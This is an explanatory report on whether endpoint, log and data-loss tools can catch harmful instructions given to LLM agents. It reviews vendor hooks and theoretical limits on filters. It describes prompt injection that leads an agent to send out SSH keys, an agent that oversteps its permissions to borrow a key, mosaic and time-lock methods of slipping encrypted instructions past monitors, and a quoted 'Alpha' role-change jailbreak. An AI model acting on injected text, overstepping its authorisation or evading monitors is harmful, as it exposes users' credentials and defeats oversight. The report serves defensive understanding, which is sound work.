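# Can security monitoring tools detect harmful intent expressed in natural language?

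## What security tools inspect, and what a harmful instruction to an AI agent looks like

Security monitoring means recording what happens on an organisation's computers and networks and searching those records for signs of attack or data theft. Most of the tools were designed when only programs and people needed watching. They record which program started, which file it opened, which address it contacted and which account logged in, and they raise an alert when a record matches a known pattern or differs from normal activity.

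Organisations now also run LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (a system trained on text to respond to text with text) to choose actions and carry them out through tools. People direct an agent in ordinary language, and an attacker who can get text into its input can do the same. The harm may then begin with a written instruction and continue through actions that the user's account is authorised to take. Whether monitoring tools can detect such harm depends first on what they record.

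*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the system that monitors AI agents at Uber, gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to "summarize this Jira ticket" (Jira is a program teams use to track tasks). The agent reads SSH keys, which are files that let anyone who has them log in to other machines, and then makes a web request. Neither step is unusual on its own, because developers' programs read SSH keys all day and nearly every program makes web requests.

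### What EDR, SIEM and DLP record

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each laptop and server and logs events there. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) compares the events logged by one commercial product, Carbon Black, with a full log of the requests that programs make to the operating system. Carbon Black logs an event when a program starts, opens a file or opens a network connection. It does not log the individual reads and writes that follow, or when the file or connection closes. An analyst can therefore learn that a program opened a file and later contacted an outside address, but not how much it read or whether it sent that data over the connection.

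Liu and colleagues say the logs are sparse because EDR rules test at most whether an access happened, never how often, how much or in what order. A fuller log would take up space with details the rules don't use. As an exception, they note that EDR products often log the full text of a script, and that detection teams write rules to match against that text.

Products differ in whether they record file reads, which matters for the SSH keys. CrowdStrike has 58 event types for written files but, as far as Liu and colleagues could tell, none for file reads. On Linux, Trend Micro's agent logs opened files only after an administrator turns on a "hypersensitive mode". Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint data collection* lists reads among the file events for Windows.

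A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects, centralises and analyses logs from across a network, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), government guidance for large organisations. A security team can then search one store instead of visiting each machine. The SIEM receives EDR events and logs from firewalls, login servers and the web proxies that relay an organisation's web traffic.

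A SIEM contains only the data that its sources send and its owners choose to keep. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* puts EDR logs at the top of its list. For files on endpoints, it lists executions, downloads and failed attempts at unauthorised access, but not successful reads by accounts with permission. It also lists recently run commands, outbound connections that the firewall allowed, and the web proxy's record of queries.

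Data loss prevention (DLP) comes closest of the three to reading text, because it examines content. Microsoft's Purview searches documents and messages for keywords and regular expressions (patterns such as "sixteen digits in groups of four"). It also runs validation functions on the matches, looks for supporting matches nearby, and uses some machine learning. A typical policy is triggered when someone emails 95 social security numbers to a recipient outside the organisation. These methods recognise kinds of data, so such a policy has nothing to match in a harmful request that contains no sensitive data.

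DLP also monitors only some of the ways data can leave. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists the activities the product covers on a laptop, including uploading or pasting through a browser, copying to a USB stick or network share, and printing. It also lists the file types covered, which are office documents, PDFs, archives, plain text, source code and a few others.

### How a tool decides to raise an alert

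The simplest method is the signature, a fixed pattern that someone has linked to attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection-rule repositories, defines a detection rule as a standing query over the fields of a log record. A rule might raise an alert whenever a process with a certain name starts and its command line contains a certain word. In Sigma, the rule format the study examines, each rule checks one record at a time and cannot count events, track their order or remember earlier ones. *After the Breach* (2024) points out in its account of EDR that attackers can often evade such rules by changing the attack slightly.

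A SIEM typically uses correlation rules, which look for patterns across several records, such as twenty failed logins followed by a successful one within five minutes. The rules can also use reference tables, so that an engineer's midnight login counts as normal if the engineer was on call.

Software that uses a statistical baseline doesn't need a description of an attack. It learns what is usual for each person, machine or service and flags what is new or far from the average. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends baselines against "living off the land", which means attacking with the legitimate tools already on a system, but says that such activity remains difficult to identify. An AI agent that follows an attacker's written instruction is a clear example, because it uses the tools and permissions its own user gave it.

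*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested all of these methods on the same simulated company, which had 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day. Signatures found 73 percent of the attacks and raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Correlation rules found 69 percent and raised 4,310 false alarms a day. When the software learned to suppress rules that kept firing on harmless activity, as a security team does by hand, the correlation rules still found 60 percent of the attacks, and false alarms dropped to 62 a day. Baselines found 56 percent and raised 317 false alarms a day.

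These are best-case figures, because the simulation supplies every log and every table that links a person to a device. On a real set of login records, Canale's pipelines found the intruders' activity only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day. The simulated attacks were also familiar ones, such as stolen sessions and insiders abusing emergency access. Still, the figures give a fair idea of how the methods perform on the problem they were made for. The methods detect a good share of attacks, but how many false alarms they raise depends heavily on tuning.

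### How an LLM agent works

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into three parts: a language model, a set of tools, and a control loop that passes text between them. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop in the company's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. The program executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user without another tool call.

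One sentence from a user can thus lead to a long chain of actions. OpenAI says a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the test tasks that Li and colleagues built for their monitoring system average 28.5. The loop also combines the user's request, web pages, emails and file contents into one growing text, and nothing in the basic design stops the model from treating a sentence from a web page as an instruction.

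Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. As Li and colleagues describe it, the agent program, such as the code editor Cursor, acts as the host and connects to MCP servers, which offer tools for tasks such as reading files, querying a database or fetching a Jira ticket. A company can add a server without writing a custom connector for it, and by 2025 one public directory listed more than 16,800 servers. Third parties wrote or run many of them, so a compromised server is another way for hostile text or code to reach an agent.

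### Three meanings of "harmful intent"

The user may intend the harm. In a variant of the ticket case, a disgruntled employee tells the agent to collect the SSH keys on a shared machine and send them to an outside address. Unless the employee disguises the request, the intent is explicit in the prompt, so a monitor with access to the prompt has evidence of it.

In other cases the user is innocent, and an attacker has planted the instruction in something the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. For example, the ticket might contain a sentence, perhaps in a form a human reader would overlook, telling whoever processes it to send the SSH keys to a certain address "for verification", and the agent complies as if its user had asked. Zheng and colleagues sketch a similar case in which a user asks an agent to tidy up some code. The agent looks for documentation on the web, reads a page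 containing a malicious prompt, and writes a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the code. A monitor that reads only the user's prompt would miss the attack, because the request is legitimate and the evidence is in the fetched page and in the mismatch between the request and what followed.

The agent may also overstep without an attacker. Suppose the ticket refers to code in a private repository that the agent cannot open. To produce a thorough summary, the agent requests the SSH key and uses it to download the code. Nobody wrote a harmful sentence, and "intent" is a loose word for what happened. A monitor can instead judge how far the agent's actions departed from what the user asked for. The test set of Li and colleagues includes milder cases, in which actions are not malicious in themselves but break a company's policy.

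On the machine, all of these leave much the same trail: a process opened a key file and then contacted an outside address.

### The ticket, step by step

The table below covers the prompt-injection version, assuming that the agent reads files with a built-in tool and that the security products lack the additions vendors have since made for agents.

| Step | EDR | SIEM | DLP | Missing from the record |
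|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the ticket | At most, a write to the agent's history file | Nothing | Nothing | The request |
| The agent fetches the ticket | A connection to the ticket server | An allowed connection | Nothing | The ticket's text, with the planted sentence |
| The model requests the SSH key and the agent reads it | A file-open event in some products, nothing in others | Whatever the EDR forwards | Nothing, as the key is not a listed file type | The model's output, and the lack of any reason to open the key |
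| The agent sends the longer prompt, key included, back to the model | A connection to the model's provider | An allowed connection | Nothing | The key's presence in the prompt |
| The agent makes a web request that carries the key | The process, the address and the time | Firewall and proxy entries for the address | Nothing, as no browser is involved | The content sent, and the sentence that prompted it |
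| The agent returns a summary | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The answer, and its silence about the key |

The fourth row follows from the agent's loop, which adds whatever a tool call returns to the next prompt. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the key therefore leaves the machine before the attacker receives anything.

The older tools could still detect this theft. In a product that logs file opens, a signature could fire when any unfamiliar program opens the SSH folder. If the agent had used a shell command to read the key, the command line would contain the file's path, and more products could match it. A baseline could flag the outside address as new. A SIEM rule could join the two events and raise an alert within a minute or so.

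Such a rule also catches a developer who asks an agent to register a new SSH key with a code-hosting service, because that task also involves a read in that folder and a web request. The address may distinguish the two cases if someone has listed the permitted addresses. The instruction given to the agent would settle which case it is, but none of the three logs contains it.

DLP fails here for the more mundane reason that the product does not inspect the right file or the right outgoing channel. A private SSH key begins with a fixed header line, so a pattern match would easily find it in any text the product inspected. Li and colleagues also report that simple checks with no language model work well on passwords and keys of a known form. Inspecting the right places would therefore fix the problem for keys, but it would help less against an injected instruction to send out a paragraph about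 a planned merger, because such a paragraph has no fixed form.

Cursor, Claude Code and similar agents store the missing text (prompts, reasoning and tool calls) in local files, which Uber's system collects and parses. The event list that Liu and colleagues published, in a paper that isn't about agents, includes processes, files and connections but not prompts. This supports what Li and colleagues say EDR lacks, although they have a product of their own to justify.

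Logs from the agent's own software have the opposite gap. They contain the request and the tool call, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command can start other programs whose actions are not recorded there. In their backdoor example, the agent's log shows a script that ran successfully, and the system's log shows a process writing to a file. Somebody has to compare the two logs and judge whether the write served the request.

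### Counting hits and false alarms

Any monitor, whether it matches patterns or interprets language, makes two kinds of error: it misses harmful items and it flags harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested several on 302 agent tasks, of which 42 were attacks. One of them, a published guardrail called ALRPHFS, compares an agent's behaviour with 301 stored attack patterns and passes unclear cases to a language model. It produced these counts:

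| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Harmless tasks | 34 | 226 | 260 |
| Total | 51 | 251 | 302 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 17 of 42, or 40 percent. The miss rate is the remaining 60 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, 34 of 260, or 13 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 17 of 51, or 33 percent. The base rate is the share of all items, flagged or not, that are harmful, 42 of 302, or 14 percent.

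People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. In this table, the same 34 mistakes produce a false-positive rate of 13 percent but make up 67 percent of the alerts. An analyst working through those alerts would therefore find that most are false. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a flood of false alarms produces "alert fatigue", in which a team misses real incidents or reaches them late. Precision also depends on the base rate of attacks, which is set by the workplace, not the monitor. One in seven tasks in this test was an attack. Attacks are far rarer in ordinary use, so precision is lower there even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

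## What theory says about recognising harm from text

Better rules, fuller logs or a more capable model would remove some of a monitor's errors. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied whether such improvements could remove all of them, first for virus detection and later for filters on language models. Their proofs seem to limit what any monitor that reads prompts can detect, but how much depends on what each proof assumes and whether it concerns a monitor that never errs or one that rarely does.

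### Cohen's proof about viruses

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can examine other programs and always tell correctly which of them are viruses. A virus, in Cohen's definition, is a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof starts from a perfect detector and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a detector D takes any program as input and always returns the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus".
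2. Write a program CV (for "contradictory virus") that contains D and begins by running D on CV's own code.
3. Make CV do the opposite of whatever D returns. After "virus", CV infects nothing. After "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
4. If D returned "virus", CV never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong. If D returned "not a virus", CV is a virus and D was wrong again.

So D cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when, as here, no program can answer it correctly for every input.

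The proof shows that every detector misjudges at least one program, but it doesn't show how often people will encounter such programs. CV is also unusual because it must contain the detector it defeats. A detector that flags CV raises a false alarm about a program whose only purpose is to fool detectors, and most users could tolerate that mistake.

Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, some check will catch it. If a virus's first line is always 1234567, for example, a tool can look for that line. An attacker who learns of the check can change the line to 123456, so some virus can get past any given check. Cohen suggested accepting errors in both directions, flagging some harmless programs and missing some viruses, in order to catch a large number of them. Antivirus products make this trade-off and are still useful, because the same virus tends to reach many machines, and once a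 vendor has a signature for it, every customer can block further copies. Evans (2017) similarly concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that researchers should redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice even if nothing can work in theory.

### Filtering text by meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the virus result to filters that judge text by its meaning, because the text that goes into or comes out of a language model can contain or describe a program. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, under which any property of what programs do is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. One such property is whether a program ever sends a file to an outside address. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code's text, such as whether it contains the word "send", which a simple search can check. A filter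 that blocked every text describing a harmful program, and no other text, would have to decide what programs do, so no such filter can exist.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle with malware as evidence that the problem stays hard on real machines. A more important limit for agents is that the difficulty comes from computation hidden in the text. The instruction "send the SSH keys to this address" hides no computation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a monitor to misread it.

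A second argument by Glukhov and colleagues covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, and that a filter must treat an encoded harmful text as harmful whenever the recipient can decode it. For any permitted output, such as a soup recipe, some encoding turns a harmful text into exactly that output. A filter with access only to the output cannot rule out that the recipient knows how to decode it. To be safe, the filter must block the recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other output, so the only consistent policies are to allow all outputs or none.

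This conclusion treats the possibility of a hidden message as a violation. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, attackers usually don't know in advance what the model will write, so they can't design an encoding that turns it into soup recipes. They would use ordinary encryption, which produces what looks like random characters. A filter can block such output, though this inconveniences people with honest reasons for sending encrypted data. The all-or-nothing result also doesn't apply to filters that check inputs and outputs together, although the undecidability result still does. A monitor with access to an agent's whole session can often check the request to encode as well as the encoded output.

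### Harm made of harmless parts

A filter that judges every text correctly can still let harm through. Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack they call a mosaic prompt. One example is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In separate conversations, a user asks for a function that saves keystrokes to a file, a function that sends a file to a server, and an email in which a company invites the recipient to download an attachment. Each has ordinary uses, and the user combines them outside the model. Even if a filter permits only two different outputs, a user can treat one as 0 and the other as 1 and extract a forbidden text bit by bit, provided the model follows instructions well enough.

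The user must know how to combine the pieces, though, and someone who knows that may gain little from the model. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that prints the letters of the alphabet hasn't revealed anything by doing so.

With an agent, harmless steps can be combined into a harmful act inside the monitored system. In the ticket case from the previous section, reading the SSH key and making a web request are harmless separately but amount to theft together. A monitor that checks each tool call separately would pass both, while one that considers the whole session can evaluate them together. Attackers can respond by spreading the steps over several sessions or accounts. The mosaic argument therefore strongly supports giving monitors a long memory, but it gives little reason to think they would fail with access to the full record.

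### Where exact enforcement is possible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, determined which policies a guard, a program that blocks or passes each text, can enforce without error. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts. If the guarded model can produce any text of any length, a guard that never errs exists if and only if the policy is decidable. For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This is also true when the guard is a language model, because a language model is a program.

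A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely in use. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any false-alarm rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate. Some finite collection of texts makes up more than, say, 99.9 percent of what the model will write. The guard passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else, so its false alarms affect fewer than 0.1 percent of outputs. But somebody has to label the collection correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single procedure can do that for every collection. Theory thus allows for a highly accurate monitor but doesn't provide a way to build it, and only tests can show how close a real monitor comes to that accuracy.

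Such averages describe ordinary use, but an attacker looks for texts on which the guard fails. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that a use comes from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker then gets a forbidden text past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss from such a text. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however well the guard handles everyone else's texts.

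Actions can be easier to judge than text. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, cites Rice's theorem to argue that no analysis can determine for every program whether an agent "only accesses approved APIs" (the interfaces through which programs call services). This is correct when the analysis has to predict behaviour from a program's code, but a monitor that intercepts each call can check it against a list of approved APIs and block it if it isn't listed. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if it observes every action, can stop each one before it happens, and has a definite list of what to forbid.

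A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly and still block legitimate work if the rule is too broad. For example, the rule "never contact an outside address after opening an SSH key" would stop a developer who asked an agent to register a new key. Amer and colleagues also note that some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and that the harm lies in what they write. To detect those programs, the monitor still has to judge content.

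### Filters with less computing power than the model

Undecidability concerns what a monitor could do with unlimited time. In practice, companies usually want the monitor to cost less to run than the model it watches. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt filter with less compute than the model can't always work, under an assumption from cryptography.

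The assumption is that the kind of time-lock puzzle Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996 is secure. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is r^(2^t) mod n, which means starting with r and squaring t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Someone who knows p and q can compute this faster by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

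In a toy case with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 reduces to 4, and the solution is 2^4 = 16. Someone who knows only that n = 77 gets the same answer by squaring ten times. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the shortcut takes a moment, while repeated squaring takes hours. The puzzle is secure if nobody can factor n quickly or speed up the squaring by using many processors at once.

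Ball and colleagues start with any language model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. They prove that there is then an altered model, and a second source of prompts, with these properties:

- Prompts from the second source make the altered model behave as if it had received a harmful prompt of the attacker's choice.
- On innocent prompts, the altered model almost always behaves just like the original.
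- No filter that runs much faster than the altered model can tell the two sources apart with more than a slight advantage over guessing.

"Much faster" means that the filter's running time stays below t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1 that Ball and colleagues don't specify. If ε were one half, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps to solve would defeat filters limited to fewer than about a million steps. Because ε is unspecified, the theorem gives no figure for a particular pair of model and filter.

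In the proof, an attacker hides an encrypted instruction in ordinary prose. A program that generates text makes many random choices between plausible next words. The attacker lets the encrypted data determine those choices, and since encrypted data looks random, the prompt reads like any other. The altered model recovers the data from the words, solves a puzzle to get the key, and follows the decrypted instruction. The filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

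Ball and colleagues concede that a model that looks for such puzzles is contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses lead to real attacks, as in 2016, when a thief took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. This is a fair reason to reject any guarantee that relies on a filter that uses little compute to protect a model of unknown origin. But we can infer little from it about how often the same filter would catch a plainly worded instruction to an ordinary commercial model, which doesn't look for puzzles.

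A monitor can also examine an agent's actions, not just its prompt. An agent that decrypts a hidden order to steal a key must still open the key file and send its contents somewhere. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about outputs, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But that theorem concerns outputs whose harm is itself hard to recognise, and they say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Harm is fairly easy to judge when an agent sends a private key to an unknown address.

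Advances in code-breaking could undermine the main proof, because a fast way to factor large numbers, or a quantum computer, would solve the puzzles it relies on. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies didn't name an algorithm, so the announcement doesn't settle whether factoring has become easier. They said the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

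Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles on a problem that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to those puzzles. In another version of the theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key instead of using a time-lock puzzle, and the proof needs no hardness assumption for a single hidden prompt. If factoring turned out to be easy, the proof of the main theorem would fail, but filters that use little compute would be no better at interpreting plain English than they are now.

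### Intent and authorisation

Whether a text is harmful often depends on who sends it, although the arguments so far assume that each text is either harmful or harmless. "Try the default password on every server in this list" is routine work when it comes from a tester the company hired to find weaknesses, and an attack when it comes from an intruder. The words are the same, so no analysis of the text alone can tell the two cases apart. Cohen met this problem when he considered detecting viruses by their behaviour, because the system services that viruses use are "legitimate in legitimate uses". Even a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

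Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, used 4,200 pairs of emails to test an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. In one pair, the first email claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to acknowledge such messages, while the second mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Whether the assistant should reply depended on whether its user had asked only for a summary or had asked it to confirm receipt.

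Without access to the user's request, two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, had to pick out the emails that claimed authority. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The test was hard for them because they detect phrases like "ignore all instructions", and these emails had none. A classifier trained on examples like these would probably learn to spot claims of authority, but it still couldn't tell true claims from false ones, because checking them requires the company's records or the user's instructions.

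Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a general argument about situations that look identical to an agent. Suppose a manager has approved a payment in one situation, and an attacker has invented the approval in the other. Because the agent can't distinguish them, it will make the payment with the same probability, p, in both. It carries out a share p of the attacks and refuses a share 1 − p of the legitimate requests, so the two error rates always add up to 100 percent. A monitor with no more information than the agent faces the same trade-off.

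When cases look the same to the monitor, this argument rules out useful detection as well as perfect detection, because the monitor can do no better than chance. But someone can tell the cases apart by calling the manager, checking the approval record or verifying a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish that such pairs will always exist, because that depends on what an agent can verify. They do expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work more independently.

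A check of this kind establishes authorisation (what someone is allowed to ask for) but not intent (what they want to bring about). An organisation can write down who may do what, but a monitor can only infer what people want. The disgruntled employee may have permission to read every key on the shared machine and still be planning a theft. The agent that borrowed an SSH key to write a more thorough summary exceeded its permission, although nobody wished any harm. A monitor can judge a planted instruction by authorisation alone, because the author of a ticket has no right to make another person's agent send out keys, whatever the motive.

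To judge authorisation, a monitor needs facts from outside the sentence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their list of these facts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it moves. In the ticket case, a login credential is about to go to an unknown address. The authority for sending it is a sentence in a ticket, which reveals the attack.

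Access control is one way to act on such facts. Glukhov and colleagues propose giving every user, tool and file a level of trust, and letting a tool carry out an instruction only if the source is trusted at least as much as the tool. They admit that such strict rules make a system less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. An agent forbidden to act on the contents of emails would ignore the approval even if it was real.

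Clearer information about what the user has delegated seems to help agents refuse improper requests. In 300 scenarios, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited job and then a request outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the improper request 29.9 percent of the time when it had no earlier messages, and 7.0 percent of the time after a run of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2 to 24.5 percent. In another test, a colleague's email asked for a permitted task and for a message to an outsider that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34 percent of cases, and in none once the user had stated that outside communication needed sign-off. Both tests were of agents, and a separate monitor might do better or worse with the same information.

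## How endpoint, log and data-loss products have been changed to cover AI agents

To judge whether an agent's action serves its user, a monitor needs the user's request, the text the agent read and the action the agent chose. Conventional endpoint and network logs contain almost none of this data. Security companies began collecting it in 2025 and 2026, mostly by extending products their customers already ran. Most public information about these additions comes from the companies that sell them. A few outside practitioners have inspected Microsoft's version, but none measured what share of attacks it catches.

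### Endpoint protection inside the agent's loop

Conventional EDR products treat an AI agent like any other program. Microsoft's *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) says that this leaves security teams with little context for investigating what an agent has done. Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, now finds and lists more than 20 kinds of agent on Windows and Mac computers. Each entry includes the user the agent runs as, the MCP servers it connects to, and risky settings such as automatic approval of actions. For a handful of these agents, a Defender feature called AI agent runtime protection also examines the text that passes through the agent's loop.

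Microsoft Defender monitors AI agents through hooks, which are points where the agent program pauses, sends data to an outside program and waits for a reply. Defender inspects the data when the user submits a prompt, when the model has requested a tool call that hasn't run yet, and when a tool has returned its result. In block mode, it stops what it classifies as malicious and notifies the user and the security team. In audit mode, it raises an alert but lets the agent continue.

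With the ticket that tells an agent to send out SSH keys, Defender would receive the user's request for a summary, then the ticket's text with the planted sentence, then the model's request to open the key file. Process monitoring would at best record that the agent opened the file. A hook also lets Defender respond before the tool runs. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* compares the two approaches and points out that EDR often detects only the action that follows. The older monitoring remains useful if the agent then downloads malware or contacts an address with a bad reputation.

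Defender can have access to the text and still misinterpret it. Microsoft says Defender scans the data from each hook for prompt injection. In its overview of the feature, Microsoft doesn't explain how the scan reaches a verdict or whether it compares a tool call with the user's earlier request, and it gives no recall or false-positive rate. The sentence in the ticket could be a polite request for verification, and in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, Meta's Prompt Guard did poorly on emails without telltale phrases.

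A scan for prompt injection could also miss the disgruntled employee's open request and the agent that oversteps on its own. Microsoft says the feature helps detect "dangerous actions" too, which might cover both cases, but its example is an injection, and the resulting alert is titled "Suspicious AI prompt injection".

Independent testing so far is limited. In a setup guide, Appel triggered a block by telling the agent that it was now "Alpha", a system that ignores safety guidelines. Defender logged the prompt as "Trojan:AIMCP/PromptInjection.A!Hook", a name styled like those of ordinary malware detections. The prompt is a fixed text ending in a long identifier, so blocking it shows that the hook works but is poor evidence that Defender would catch reworded attacks. One reader of the guide commented that Microsoft's test prompt had raised no alert with the feature switched on.

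The comparison by pisinger didn't include an attack. On pisinger's computer, the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI had five hooks, each running the same Defender program with a time limit of 12 seconds. If that program is missing, the hook's command ends without scanning anything. A trace of the program's activity showed it starting and reading settings, but pisinger warns against treating the trace as proof of detection coverage.

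Microsoft advises customers to start in audit mode on a few devices, review the alerts for one or two weeks and report false positives to the company. It recommends turning on blocking only after confirming that the alerts are accurate, so in effect each customer has to measure the false-alarm rate itself.

### Which agents the products cover

Agent makers decide whether to provide hooks, so coverage varies. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), an inspection for the firm Compass Security, listed four supported local agents in November 2026: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. Appel's list omits Codex but adds Claude Desktop's code mode and two extensions for the code editor VS Code. Neither list includes Cursor, although Defender can detect that it is present.

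For some agents without hooks, Defender can inspect the traffic between the agent and the model's provider. Appel lists ChatGPT Desktop and the autonomous agent OpenClaw as covered. This method doesn't work with agents that accept only one specific encryption certificate or that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. Scalzi found in November that runtime protection for local agents was available only in Defender's beta channel, and recommended testing it on a few devices first.

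Scalzi also examined Defender XDR, which combines Microsoft's alerts from endpoints, email, accounts and cloud services. It covers agents that customers build in Microsoft's own cloud tools (Copilot Studio, Foundry and Copilot Agent Builder), outside agents that use Microsoft's Agent 365 development kit, and local agents. Each managed agent gets its own directory identity with an owner and sign-in logs, so an analyst can at least find out who is responsible for it. Defender XDR does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot or Security Copilot, because Microsoft operates those assistants itself. Their activity goes to Purview, Microsoft's data-protection product, and customers can then send it to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM.

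Scalzi says Defender customers may need an Agent 365 add-on or the new E7 licence for some of these features. Appel lists several licences that are enough to protect local agents, including Defender for Endpoint Plan 2. The default rule for real-time protection only audits, so Scalzi recommends adding a rule that blocks. An administrator must turn on "prompt evidence collection" before analysts can read excerpts of conversations between users and agents.

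Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes a check before each tool call made by an agent built in Copilot Studio. If no verdict arrives in time, the agent proceeds as if the call had been approved, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). This keeps a slow check from halting business processes, but it also lets actions through when the monitor is overloaded. For agents managed through Agent 365, Trent notes that Defender inspects tool calls only if they pass through Microsoft's own MCP service or through MCP tools that the customer has registered.

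### CrowdStrike's version

CrowdStrike, another large EDR vendor, sells its additions as a separate product. CrowdStrike (2025) announced the general release of Falcon AI Detection and Response (AIDR) in December 2025 and turned it into Falcon Guardian the following September. In its *Introduction to AIDR*, the company argues that EDR cannot evaluate whether a prompt contains malicious instructions. CrowdStrike is conceding a limit of a product it sells, though the argument also helps it sell the new one.

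CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* describes what the product receives from the coding agent Claude Code. The collector uses hooks at the same three moments as Defender and sends the data to CrowdStrike's servers, which return a decision to allow, block or alter it. The collector doesn't receive the model's responses, its extended reasoning, the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's maker or operator) or the context of subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). In the ticket case, an analyst would have the request, the ticket and the tool calls, but not the agent's final summary, which leaves out the theft.

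For other programs, CrowdStrike can read prompts from network traffic. *Network Inspection* lists Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and many chat applications, all on Windows. This method can only report, not block, and it ignores attachments and any event larger than 1 MiB, or roughly a million characters. A long session's prompt could grow past that limit, and an attacker might try to make this happen.

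CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents at runtime* advertises 99 percent "detection efficacy" for prompt attacks, with a delay of at most 100 milliseconds. Both figures come from internal benchmark testing, according to a footnote. CrowdStrike doesn't define efficacy there or give a false-positive rate. A filter that blocked every prompt would detect 100 percent of attacks, so nobody can judge the 99 percent figure without knowing how many harmless prompts the product also flags.

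According to CrowdStrike (2026), Falcon Guardian links a user's prompt to the agent's tool call and to the processes and connections that followed, for supported agents. An analyst could then see in one place that someone asked for a summary, the agent read an SSH key, and a web request went to an unknown address. Neither the agent's logs nor the operating system's logs contain this whole sequence. Someone still has to judge whether the request justified the action, and CrowdStrike also announced a paid service in which its own analysts "assess intent" around the clock.

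### New fields for prompts, agents and tool calls

A SIEM can use prompts and tool calls only if they arrive in a form it can search. If each agent uses different field names, an engineer has to write each rule several times. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, has developed shared field names for generative AI.

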